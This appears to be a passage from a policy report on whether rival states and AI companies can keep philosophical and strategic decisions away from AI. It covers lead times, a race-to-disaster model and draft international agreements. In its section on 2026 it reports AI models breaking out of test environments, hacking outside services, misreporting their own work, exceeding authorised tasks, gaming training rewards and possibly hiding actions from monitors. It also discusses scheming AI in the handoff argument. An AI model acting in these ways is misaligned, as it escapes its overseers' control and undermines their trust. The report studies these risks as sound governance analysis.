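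The calculation also assumes that B keeps up its pace after A stops. If B has been copying A, it may slow down once there is nothing new to copy. But if B steals A's best system, A loses its lead at once.

Under a decision deferral, A keeps building. It gives up whatever advantage the withheld decisions would have brought, and it has to wait while people review them. The lost advantage can be large, but it doesn't double every four months. In the earlier bargaining example, B's commitment left A with 20 points instead of the 50 it might have had, and A loses those 30 points however long its deferral lasts.

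Human review uses up lead time only if it slows development. If review slows A's progress by a fraction *s*, a lead of length *L* lasts for *L*/*s*. In a capability deferral, *s* is 100%.

| Slowdown | Lead lost per year | How long a 3-month lead lasts | How long a 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 15 months | 5 years |
| 5% | 18 days | 5 years | 20 years |
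| 1% | 4 days | 25 years | 100 years |

A lone actor can therefore sustain a deferral until human enhancement arrives only if it slows the actor by a few percent at most. Some decisions would meet this condition. For example, engineers can keep working while a parliament debates what to do with distant galaxies. Decisions about the values given to successor AI systems are much harder to defer without a larger slowdown, because a careful review could delay each release.

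The slowdown would probably also grow over time. If A's systems think fifty times faster than people, they could do almost two years' worth of human thinking during a two-week review. A review that was a minor nuisance when the deferral began could become the slowest step in A's work.

### The argument for early handoff

Some people think a front-runner with a short lead should hand philosophical decisions over to AI early, because humans can't do the necessary thinking before the rival catches up.

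In a hypothetical case, a well-meaning company has a reckless rival three months away from building AI that can rapidly improve its own software. The company has to find a way to manage the danger. This might require breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To fit that work into three months, the company must work 100 to 500 times faster than usual.

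AI might manage this if nobody had to check its work. If it thinks 50 times faster than a person, expanding from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 multiplies progress by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock triples it, the total speed-up is 1,500 to 3,000 times, which leaves a comfortable margin. But to check conceptual research, people have to follow the reasoning and build up the same intuitions, which is nearly as hard as doing the research. With proper checks, the speed-up might be only tenfold, so three months would yield two and a half years of progress.

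On this argument, the company should stop checking and let its AI systems make most research and strategic decisions. It should also use the weakest systems that can do the job, because stronger ones take longer to build, which uses up the lead, and are probably more likely to scheme, meaning secretly pursue their own aims.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops a similar strategy. It recommends starting with systems that are no better in quality than top human experts. It puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks after a successful initial handoff at over 90%, followed by a question mark, even with a small lead such as one month. It also acknowledges that a rushed handoff would be extremely dangerous and that more time would be much better.

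#### Testing the assumptions

All the numbers in this argument are guesses. Fast thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month, and 100,000 copies of one system may share the same blind spots. If better tools raised the speed-up for checked work from tenfold to fiftyfold, people could supervise 25 years' worth of research in six months.

The systems also have to be about as good as capable human thinkers at work nobody can check, and good code and correct proofs don't establish that. If the AI is noticeably worse than people at this work, its speed only produces more bad work. If it is scheming, the company may not get a second chance, because it has handed over control of its data centres. The advice to use weaker systems could backfire, because some scheming may come from badly designed training exercises, and stronger systems might need fewer such exercises.

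The most doubtful assumption is that all the work must be finished before the rival arrives. To survive the rival's arrival, the company might need better computer security, safety methods the rival would be willing to adopt, or a deal. It doesn't need to know by then what makes a life go well or how to divide the stars. The estimate of 25 to 125 years may mix urgent problems with others that could wait for centuries. If the urgent problems took only two and a half years of ordinary research, the company could finish that research in three months with people still checking everything.

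Redwood Research also relaxes this assumption. It says the AI systems don't need enough lead time at the start to finish everything, as long as they can keep gaining more. They might negotiate with foreign rivals, sabotage them, or argue for new policies.

However, people may be able to gain time too. With a tenfold speed-up, 25 years of research would take two and a half years, and 125 years would take twelve and a half. A company that extended its lead from three months to two and a half years could complete the 25 years of research without any handoff. Extending a lead that much would be hard, but handing off would mean trusting an AI whose work nobody can check, which is also a lot to ask. A short lead is therefore as much a reason to look for ways to lengthen it as to hand off.

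Outside events might also help. The rival could run into technical trouble, or a government could step in. A company that hands off to a scheming AI after one month loses the chance of either happening in the next five months.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't justify letting AI settle everything. Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AI on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive. Its strategy conflicts with postponing AI decisions about grand strategy, but Redwood still wants humans to control long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

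### What AI companies did in 2026

The case for early handoff also assumes that the leading company is willing to use up its lead on safety. In 2026 several companies had to decide whether to do this.

In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both talked about pausing if others did the same. If they meant it, their statements fit an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could safely say the same thing if it expected another company to refuse.

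Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It withdrew the commitment in February, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

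Anthropic argued that the world ends up less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. This may be true when the lab that stops is more careful than the others. But every lab can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all do, none will stop, even if they would all prefer that everyone stop.

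#### The summer pauses

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, did pause some of its work that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

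OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains what the company stopped. Immediately after the incident, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post came out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the company had held back certain larger runs for more than two weeks. Smaller training runs continued throughout.

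OpenAI reported that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This gives a sense of how much computing power a permanent safeguard can require, though it doesn't mean research slowed by 20%. The company accepted these burdens while expecting others to catch up. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered an August briefing where chief scientist Jakob Pachocki talked about the urgency of preparing for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

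Anthropic at first said it did not need such a pause because its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that would call for one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this on 19 August and noted that neither company was actually stopping. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out the reversal in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

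Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (Reuters) that Anthropic suspended external evaluations and briefly stopped internal testing because Claude models had hacked into outside systems during security evaluations. It also paused some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks to make sure it wasn't rewarding models for evading monitoring. It had flagged problems in more than 10% of its exercises, including ways for a model to earn rewards without doing the task. By 31 August, most of the paused exercises had resumed, and Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Dey judged Anthropic's measures narrower than OpenAI's.

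#### September to November

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

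OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough to restart training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

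In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything involving safety and alignment meant a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

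The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. If that ability shortens doubling times, future pauses of the same length will put a developer further behind its rivals.

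#### Whether rivals gained

There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost ground. By OpenAI's own figures, its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which Fable used a fallback model.

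A loss would have been hard to see anyway. OpenAI's two main training pauses totaled about 25 days. With a four-month doubling time, even a complete stop of that length would cause a loss of only about 15%, and these pauses were partial. Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, so OpenAI's closest rival wasn't training at full speed the whole time.

Nobody has shown that investors reacted to the pauses, though they may have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, while Anthropic was days away from its own. It doesn't connect the postponement with the pauses.

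These cases show that leading AI companies can hold back for a few weeks when they are worried about security. A deferral of philosophical decisions would have to last far longer. Those pauses were manageable because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to failures that everyone could see, and they could resume once engineers had made repairs. A badly settled question of value may never cause a visible incident, and no repair would show that it was safe to let AI settle the next one.

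Neither company paused to keep AI from settling a question of value. OpenAI even plans to give AI more responsibility, since it expects its models to drive most of its security work soon. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, covers alignment, containment, monitoring and protection against misuse. A company could meet high standards on all four and still let its AI decide the state's bargaining policy.

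### When waiting alone is affordable

A more hopeful reading of 2026 is that a developer waiting alone may lose a few weeks but gain trust worth more than the lost time. Business customers don't want a model that misreports what it has done, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have helped OpenAI's reputation as well as safety. Regulators were also watching. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, and European regulators were in talks with both companies.

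It seems plausible that customers and allies would reward restraint on product safety. This is less convincing for philosophical decisions, because they can reward only the restraint they can see. They would notice a model that lies about its work, but they probably wouldn't notice that a government had quietly let an AI decide how much risk its citizens should bear. Allies might prefer to deal with a state if people made its commitments, but the state would first have to convince them that people had.

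Law can also help A hold back. Suppose A's parliament passes a law that no permanent commitment is valid without human deliberation and a vote. Officials tempted to follow their AI then have less freedom to do so, and no company in A loses business to a domestic competitor that ignores the rule. The law makes restraint easier to maintain within A, but because it doesn't bind B, it doesn't reduce any disadvantage A has against B from holding back.

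A large lead reduces the danger from abroad. If A were two years ahead, it could stop building for a year and still be a year ahead, provided B kept to its previous pace. But A would have to be right about the size of its lead, and B has strong reason to hide its progress. A cautious government would plan around the shortest lead consistent with the evidence, which might be only months.

On present evidence, A can't count on sustaining a capability deferral alone for more than a few months. It could probably let humans keep deciding the final use of distant resources, the moral status of AI systems and the limits on persuasion. It could review the values of successor systems only while the reviews stayed short compared with the time between releases. On grand strategy, A could wait as long as AI advice was no better than human advice, but it would have to keep comparing the two. Waiting alone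 works worst for binding commitments, because a single one by B could seriously harm A even if A's technology never fell behind.

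## Estimating how one defection leads to others

If A can't wait alone for long, A's and B's deferrals depend on each other. A single defection could then end both, even if each government would have preferred to keep waiting. How likely this is depends largely on how much the governments trust each other and how soon each would find out if the other stopped waiting.

The most detailed analysis of this kind of situation is *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which is about companies and physical disasters rather than values. The economists examine why two AI developers might continue even though both would like to stop. They start from remarks Hassabis and Amodei made in January about pausing if others did. Amodei had added that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

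Developers also give up safety for speed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but that model is static, so developers cannot observe a rival and react. Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time, which lets them work out what a firm does when it learns, or merely fears, that its rival is still racing.

### Two firms and one disaster

Each firm improves its technology at a steady pace until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. After stopping, it keeps earning from what it has built, but those earnings fall if its rival keeps improving.

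A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies. Only developing the technology creates the hazard, so it continues if one firm stops and disappears only when both have stopped.

Suppose the rival's technology is frozen. A firm deciding whether to continue then has to compare how fast its profit would grow with the hazard. If profit would grow by 8% a year and the hazard is 10% a year, the firm should stop. If the hazard is only 5%, it should continue until rising hazard or slowing growth makes the two rates equal. Fudenberg and Koh use that point as their main benchmark.

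### When each firm sees the other stop

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes past this benchmark, where a firm left racing alone would want to stop. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, so it can safely stop first. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow.

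In the model, a more advanced rival also never weakens a firm's incentive to improve, so the last firm still racing takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

Competition can still make the outcome much more dangerous. In one example, the firms divide a growing market. If technology doesn't affect their shares, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If their shares are moderately sensitive to technology, they may carry on until it reaches 0.8.

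### When the news arrives late

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls further behind, and the disaster can still happen. It benefits from stopping only once the rival notices and stops too.

If the delay is long enough on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Each races because the other does, and disaster is certain eventually. But both firms stop in other equilibria, so a long delay in news makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

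If news travels fast enough and payoffs meet certain conditions, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, since the last firm to stop ends up with better technology. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. The war tends to be short when news is fast, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before it learns that the rival has stopped, while both lose steadily as long as the race goes on. On average, the firms overshoot the benchmark by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in news.

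### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm knows the other is rational. A firm may now face a "crazy" rival that never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. For this part, they assume a constant hazard high enough that a rational firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

Two rational firms can plan to stop racing at a known time, without waiting for confirmation, but each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears the news, but the other may never stop.

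With low trust, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain even if both firms are rational. Fear of a defector can therefore do as much damage as a real one. With intermediate trust, the firms may both stop at once, but they may also race forever because neither will risk stopping first. With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise hold out for too long. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the upper limit on that probability falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the odds of facing a rational rival double.

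### A numerical example

The following example is original to this report but uses the payoff formulas from *Racing to Ruin*. Each side starts with technology at zero, advances by one unit a year, and earns exp(*a* × own technology − *b* × rival's technology) a year. The discount rate *r* is 0.05, the hazard *λ* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.04. The table shows the total value of each outcome for two values of *a*, which measures how much a side gains from its own progress.

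| Outcome | Formula | *a* = 0.08 | *a* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 20 | 20 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *a* + *b*) | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Stop while the rival races forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *b*) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Race forever while the rival stops | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *a*) | 14.3 | 33.3 |

If both stop, each earns 1 a year forever, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5%. If both race with *a* = 0.08, their earnings grow by 4% a year, but discounting and the hazard together reduce the value of later earnings by 15% a year. The net decline is 11% a year, so racing is worth 1/0.11, or about 9.1, to each.

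With *a* = 0.08, this is an assurance game. If its rival stops, each side gets 20 from stopping and 14.3 from racing; if its rival races, it gets 5.3 from stopping and 9.1 from racing. Suppose each side can only stop now or race forever, and thinks the other will stop with probability *p*. Stopping is worth 20*p* + 5.3(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 14.3*p* + 9.1(1 − *p*). Stopping is worth more when *p* is above about 40%.

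This figure is too low for the full model, where a side can also race for a while and then stop. Even when news travels very slowly, the two sides can rely on stopping together there only if each is at least 51% sure that the other is rational.

With *a* = 0.12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 33.3 and stopping together is worth 20, so a side that knows its rival has stopped still prefers to race. Its earnings grow faster than the hazard, so it never reaches the benchmark. A penalty worth more than 13.3 would change this, but faster detection or more trust would not.

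### Why faster detection can hurt

Return to *a* = 0.08 and let the average delay before one side learns of the other's stop vary. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* then give these levels of trust:

| Average delay | No rational side stops if trust is below | Stopping together and racing forever are both possible | Never stopping is no longer an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 53% | at 53% or more | no such level |
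| 10 years | 62% | from 62% to 75% | 75% |
| 5 years | 51% | at no level | 51% |
| 1 year | 31% | at no level | 31% |
| No delay | 26% | at no level | 26% |

Suppose each side is 60% sure that the other is rational. With a delay of 20 years, they may stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to ten years, they are certain to race forever. With a delay of five years, the chance that two rational sides race forever is at most 47%, and with one year it is at most 9%.

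With a 20-year delay, a side that waits for proof that the other has stopped can expect many more years of danger, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. At ten years, waiting adds few enough years of danger to be tempting, so both sides wait for proof that never arrives, and neither stops. At five years, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a side can expect a rational rival to notice and follow fairly soon.

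(The delays look long only because everything in the example moves slowly. If every rate were twelve times higher, including the discount rate, the same table would apply with months in place of years.)

Improving monitoring only slightly might therefore make matters worse. In this example the harmful range is fairly narrow, and a large improvement helps a lot. But nobody knows the real values of *a*, *b* or the hazard, so a designer couldn't tell from the model alone whether a particular improvement would fall in that range.

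### From a shared disaster to errors about values

In the model, the disaster hits everyone, and everyone knows how likely it is. These two features matter most when applying the model to philosophical decisions. For A and B, the disaster would be an AI settling something important wrongly and irreversibly, and people who have thought hard about how likely this is disagree enormously.

In the numerical example, this disagreement changes what each government prefers. With *a* = 0.08, a government that puts the hazard above 8% a year wants to stop if its rival does. At between 4% and 8%, it prefers both stopping to both racing, but would rather race alone. Below 4%, it prefers both racing to both stopping. So if A estimates 10% and B estimates 5%, B expects 50 from racing alone and 20 from stopping together.

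To A, B then looks just like the crazy firm, although B is calmly acting on its own estimate. Assurances of B's good faith would not help A, because B could be honest and still never stop. A government persuaded by Adelstein that AI will judge values well sees no danger in letting it do so. A could try to change B's mind, but no agreed test would show which of them was right.

An error about values may also leave the party that makes it unharmed. Both governments might, for instance, profit from wrongly treating AI systems as if they didn't matter morally. The hazard to the governments would then be zero, and in the example both racing would be worth 100 to each of them, five times as much as both stopping. They would have a reason to stop only if they cared about the victims and thought their conclusion about AI systems might be wrong.

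The model therefore fits decisions about binding commitments fairly well, because two incompatible commitments can ruin both states. It is a poor fit for decisions about the moral status of AI systems, which either state could get wrong without ever suffering for it.

Even for binding commitments, the danger may depend on how many parties are racing. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh discuss how the hazard can be lower with one firm racing than with two. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year when both A and B let AI commit them, but 5% when only B does, because B's commitments then have no others to clash with. A's restraint would make B's defection safer, and racing alone would be worth 50 to B.

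In another variation, the hazard stays at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped developing. If the hazard is constant, stopping brings no safety. In the numerical example, both firms stopping would be worth only 6.7, less than the 9.1 from both racing. Some philosophical decisions carry a similarly lasting risk. An irreversible commitment stays in force after the state that made it returns to human deliberation, and bad values built into an AI system persist if nobody can correct or withdraw it.

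Finally, firms in the model can't restart once they stop, but if government A stops letting AI settle decisions and B doesn't follow, A can go back to its AI the next day. This makes going first less risky for A, but B also learns less from seeing A stop. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting for future work. Their model therefore explains how rivals enter a deferral better than it explains how a working deferral breaks down.

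### Chains of defection

How far one defection spreads depends on the number of parties and on how many defections each can tolerate. Suppose five states, A to E, are waiting. E will defect whatever the others do. D will defect once one state has, C once two have, B once three have, and A once four have. E's defection then leads all the others to defect. But if D defected only after two others had, E would be the only defector and the other four would keep waiting.

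The average patience of the five states is almost the same in both cases. A designer therefore needs to know about the members most likely to leave early, and making one of them more patient may be enough to save the arrangement. Nobody has measured how much defection any government would tolerate, and governments have reasons to misstate it. A state might claim that it would respond to the first breach in order to deter others, or that it would keep to the arrangement despite some breaches in order to reassure them.

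The states' tolerance could also shrink if each defection makes waiting harder for the rest. This could happen in at least four ways.

#### Better strategy buys better AI

Suppose B lets its AI settle its grand strategy, and the AI does this better than people would. B gains money and influence, spends them on chips and researchers, and gets an even better AI. A, which is still waiting, falls further behind each time this cycle repeats.

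Whether the gains keep growing depends on how much further improvement each one pays for. If making B's AI 10% better eventually pays for another 1%, which in turn pays for another 0.1%, the total gain levels off at about 11%. If each 10% paid for more than another 10%, the gains would keep growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this threshold for AI research with a reproduction number, much like the one for epidemics. Improvements build on one another across development cycles if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, so a steady trend wouldn't prove that A still had time. Rapid progress can also happen below the threshold.

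The best available estimate is about AI research rather than strategy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power, because better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% since AI coding agents arrived.

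So the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The estimate is very uncertain. Two of the authors had written in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The comparison of 9% with 15% also leaves out money, which is central to B's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a simpler version of their model, partly because they expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. In the fuller version, better AI also raises revenue, which buys computing power and data. The strengths of these loops add up, so together they could sustain an acceleration that no single loop could. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual AI companies already benefit from such loops, but they don't estimate the combined strength.

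A government's loop has an extra link, because its AI first has to turn better strategy into more resources. This link looks weak at present, as nobody has shown that AI chooses strategies better than people do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might improve very quickly at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as optimising algorithms, but more slowly at broader ones. In that case, B's laboratories would advance quickly whether or not B let AI settle its grand strategy. A could let AI do the same laboratory work, leave the large decisions to people and lose little.

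The speed of the loop matters as well as its strength. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), abilities can grow towards infinity by a definite date only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. A could not reach it as long as people spent even two weeks reviewing the values of each new system. B could remove that limit by dropping the reviews, although building chips and running experiments would still take time.

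B might also gain by caring less whether its future AI systems share its values. A state that doesn't mind can redesign and copy them freely, while a careful state has to check each new version. Over many generations, this could shift power towards the least careful states. If A copied B's methods now, planning to return to its own values once it was safe, it couldn't count on doing so, because without the checks it wouldn't know whether those values had survived the redesigning.

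#### Copying on suspicion

A may also defect because it wrongly believes that B already has. Suppose A is 70% sure that B is waiting when it receives a report that B's ministers have stopped holding long meetings. A would get such a report 10% of the time if B were waiting and 40% of the time if it weren't. A's confidence should then fall to 37%. In the simple version of the numerical game, A keeps waiting only if it is at least about 40% sure that B is too, so it defects. If B was waiting, it now has good evidence that A isn't, and no longer has a reason to wait.

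A single ambiguous report has then ended a deferral that both sides were keeping. If A had started 90% sure, the same report would have left it 69% sure, and it would have kept waiting. Earlier trust therefore protects against false alarms for a while, but three independent reports of this kind would lower A's confidence from 90% to about 12%.

There is some historical evidence that states copy a rival on suspicion alone. The United States started building an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany was building one, and the German project turned out to be far behind. It is harder to say how often this would happen with philosophical decisions. A bomb programme needs factories and materials that intelligence services can look for, so they can sometimes correct a false alarm. If B's cabinet is suspected of following its AI's advice too closely, there may be no comparable physical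 evidence to clear it.

The suspicion may also be partly true. B's officials might be consulting their AI in a way that they think is allowed but A considers a defection. Each government could then sincerely accuse the other of breaking the deferral first.

#### Human judgement falls out of use

Once B lets its AI make important decisions, its officials get less practice at making them. Experienced people retire, and their successors have only ever approved what the AI recommended. If B later wanted to return to the deferral, it might no longer have people able to make those decisions well. A would know this and have less reason to keep waiting for B to come back.

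B's defection could also weaken human judgement in A. If B's AI can change its position within minutes, A's officials may have to respond before they understand the question. They would then rely more on their own AI, perhaps without deciding to abandon the deferral. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, which suggests that AI advice under time pressure may be least like what officials saw in calmer tests.

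Laboratories have a clear economic motive to leave people out. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. If AI can do only some of the work, extra computing power is worth less because progress still depends on people doing the rest. The more computing power a laboratory has, the more it would gain from AI that could do the work without people. A government would face similar pressure if its AI systems had to wait for cabinet decisions.

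None of this shows that judgement declines. No study has followed officials who relied on AI for years and then had to make strategic decisions without it. Many skills fade without practice, but some people might instead learn from a good adviser. A could partly test this by asking its officials to write down their forecasts before they see the AI's, and tracking whether their accuracy falls over the years. It couldn't test their judgement about values this way, because there is no agreed answer to score it against.

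#### Early commitments bind latecomers

In a commitment race between two states, the slower state often does best to give way, so one defection needn't lead to another. With three states, giving way to the first can start a second race. Suppose A, B and C would otherwise share 100 points about equally. B's AI commits B to fight rather than accept less than 60, which leaves 40 for A and C. They could take 20 each, but if C commits to demanding 30, A does better to accept 10 than to fight. A and C therefore each have a reason to commit first, even if both disapproved of B's commitment.

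Almost all the evidence for this is theoretical, and the theory assumes that latecomers yield. In Payne's games between AI models, latecomers mostly didn't yield, though none of the models could make a truly irreversible commitment. If real governments were as stubborn, committing early would gain them less than the theory predicts and be more likely to end in war.

Commitments also limit what a later deferral can achieve. Suppose all three states regret the race and agree to let people settle such questions from now on. B's claim to 60 points and C's claim to 30 would still stand. After reflection, people could decide at most what happens to the remaining 10, and A would have little reason to join an agreement that protected B's and C's claims.

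## Drafting an agreement: what it forbids, who joins and when it ends

Rivals have the most to gain from an agreement made before anyone defects, because a later one may only protect what the early defectors have taken. They will also find it easier to agree before they know who will win.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose A and B are racing over a future worth 100 points. The winner will get 90 and the loser 10, and racing will subtract 10 from each side's total. They could instead agree now to take 50 each, whoever turns out to be ahead. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 40 on average, so both should sign.

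If B starts to pull ahead and has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 56 from the race and would refuse an equal split. In this example, each side signs only if it thinks its chance of winning is 62.5% or less. Overconfidence alone could therefore prevent a deal. If both governments rate their chances at 70%, both refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong.

Terms about values work the same way. Before the race is decided, A and B might each promise that, if it wins, it will let the other's citizens live by their own values and take part in decisions about the distant future. Each wants the other's promise because it might lose. Once B knows it has won, it has no selfish reason to make such a promise.

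American officials already believe their country is ahead in AI. In November 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States led and China came second, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). Trump added that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) A government that believes both things has little reason to share the gains equally. It may be less sure about narrower questions, such as whose AI will first make believable threats, so agreement on those could remain possible for longer.

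Agreeing early is also risky, because people who must settle precise terms within months may settle them badly. A and B could limit this risk by agreeing only on how they will decide later. For example, their negotiators could cut themselves off from news of the race until they had worked out a fuller agreement. Or each side could promise that, if it wins, it will divide resources according to a careful prediction of what both sides would have accepted before they knew the result. The second idea is hard to reconcile with a deferral, because an AI would probably make the prediction.

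### Four designs

An agreement could defer philosophical decisions in at least four ways:

| Design | What it forbids | Who has to join | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on capability | Training and research that could lead to superintelligence | The United States and China first, then every country that could build it | What people let existing AI decide |
| Agreement on uses before deployment | Deploying advanced AI for purposes the parties haven't approved | Any state close to deployment, and any state strong enough to obstruct it | Which of the contested purposes to approve |
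| Limits on binding commitments | Commitments that a government can't take back | Every state that could make a believable one | All other philosophical decisions |
| Decisions reserved to humans | Letting AI settle the decisions on a list | Every rival that would gain by letting AI settle them | Decisions not on the list, and how far people may rely on AI advice |

An agreement can combine these designs. A halt on capability gives the strongest protection but requires the parties to give up the most. A list of reserved decisions requires them to give up little, but it is the easiest to violate in practice while formally complying.

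### A halt on capability

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing such systems, potentially for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the agreement would stop AI development well short of it.

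Their main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP). They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could continue training existing models, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

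These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second limit applies to chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁴ would take about two years, so a developer who stayed under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly.

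#### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on computation wouldn't work for long on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer architecture behind current language models cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

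They would therefore restrict research on better general training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

#### Who controls the agreement

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The head of that body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

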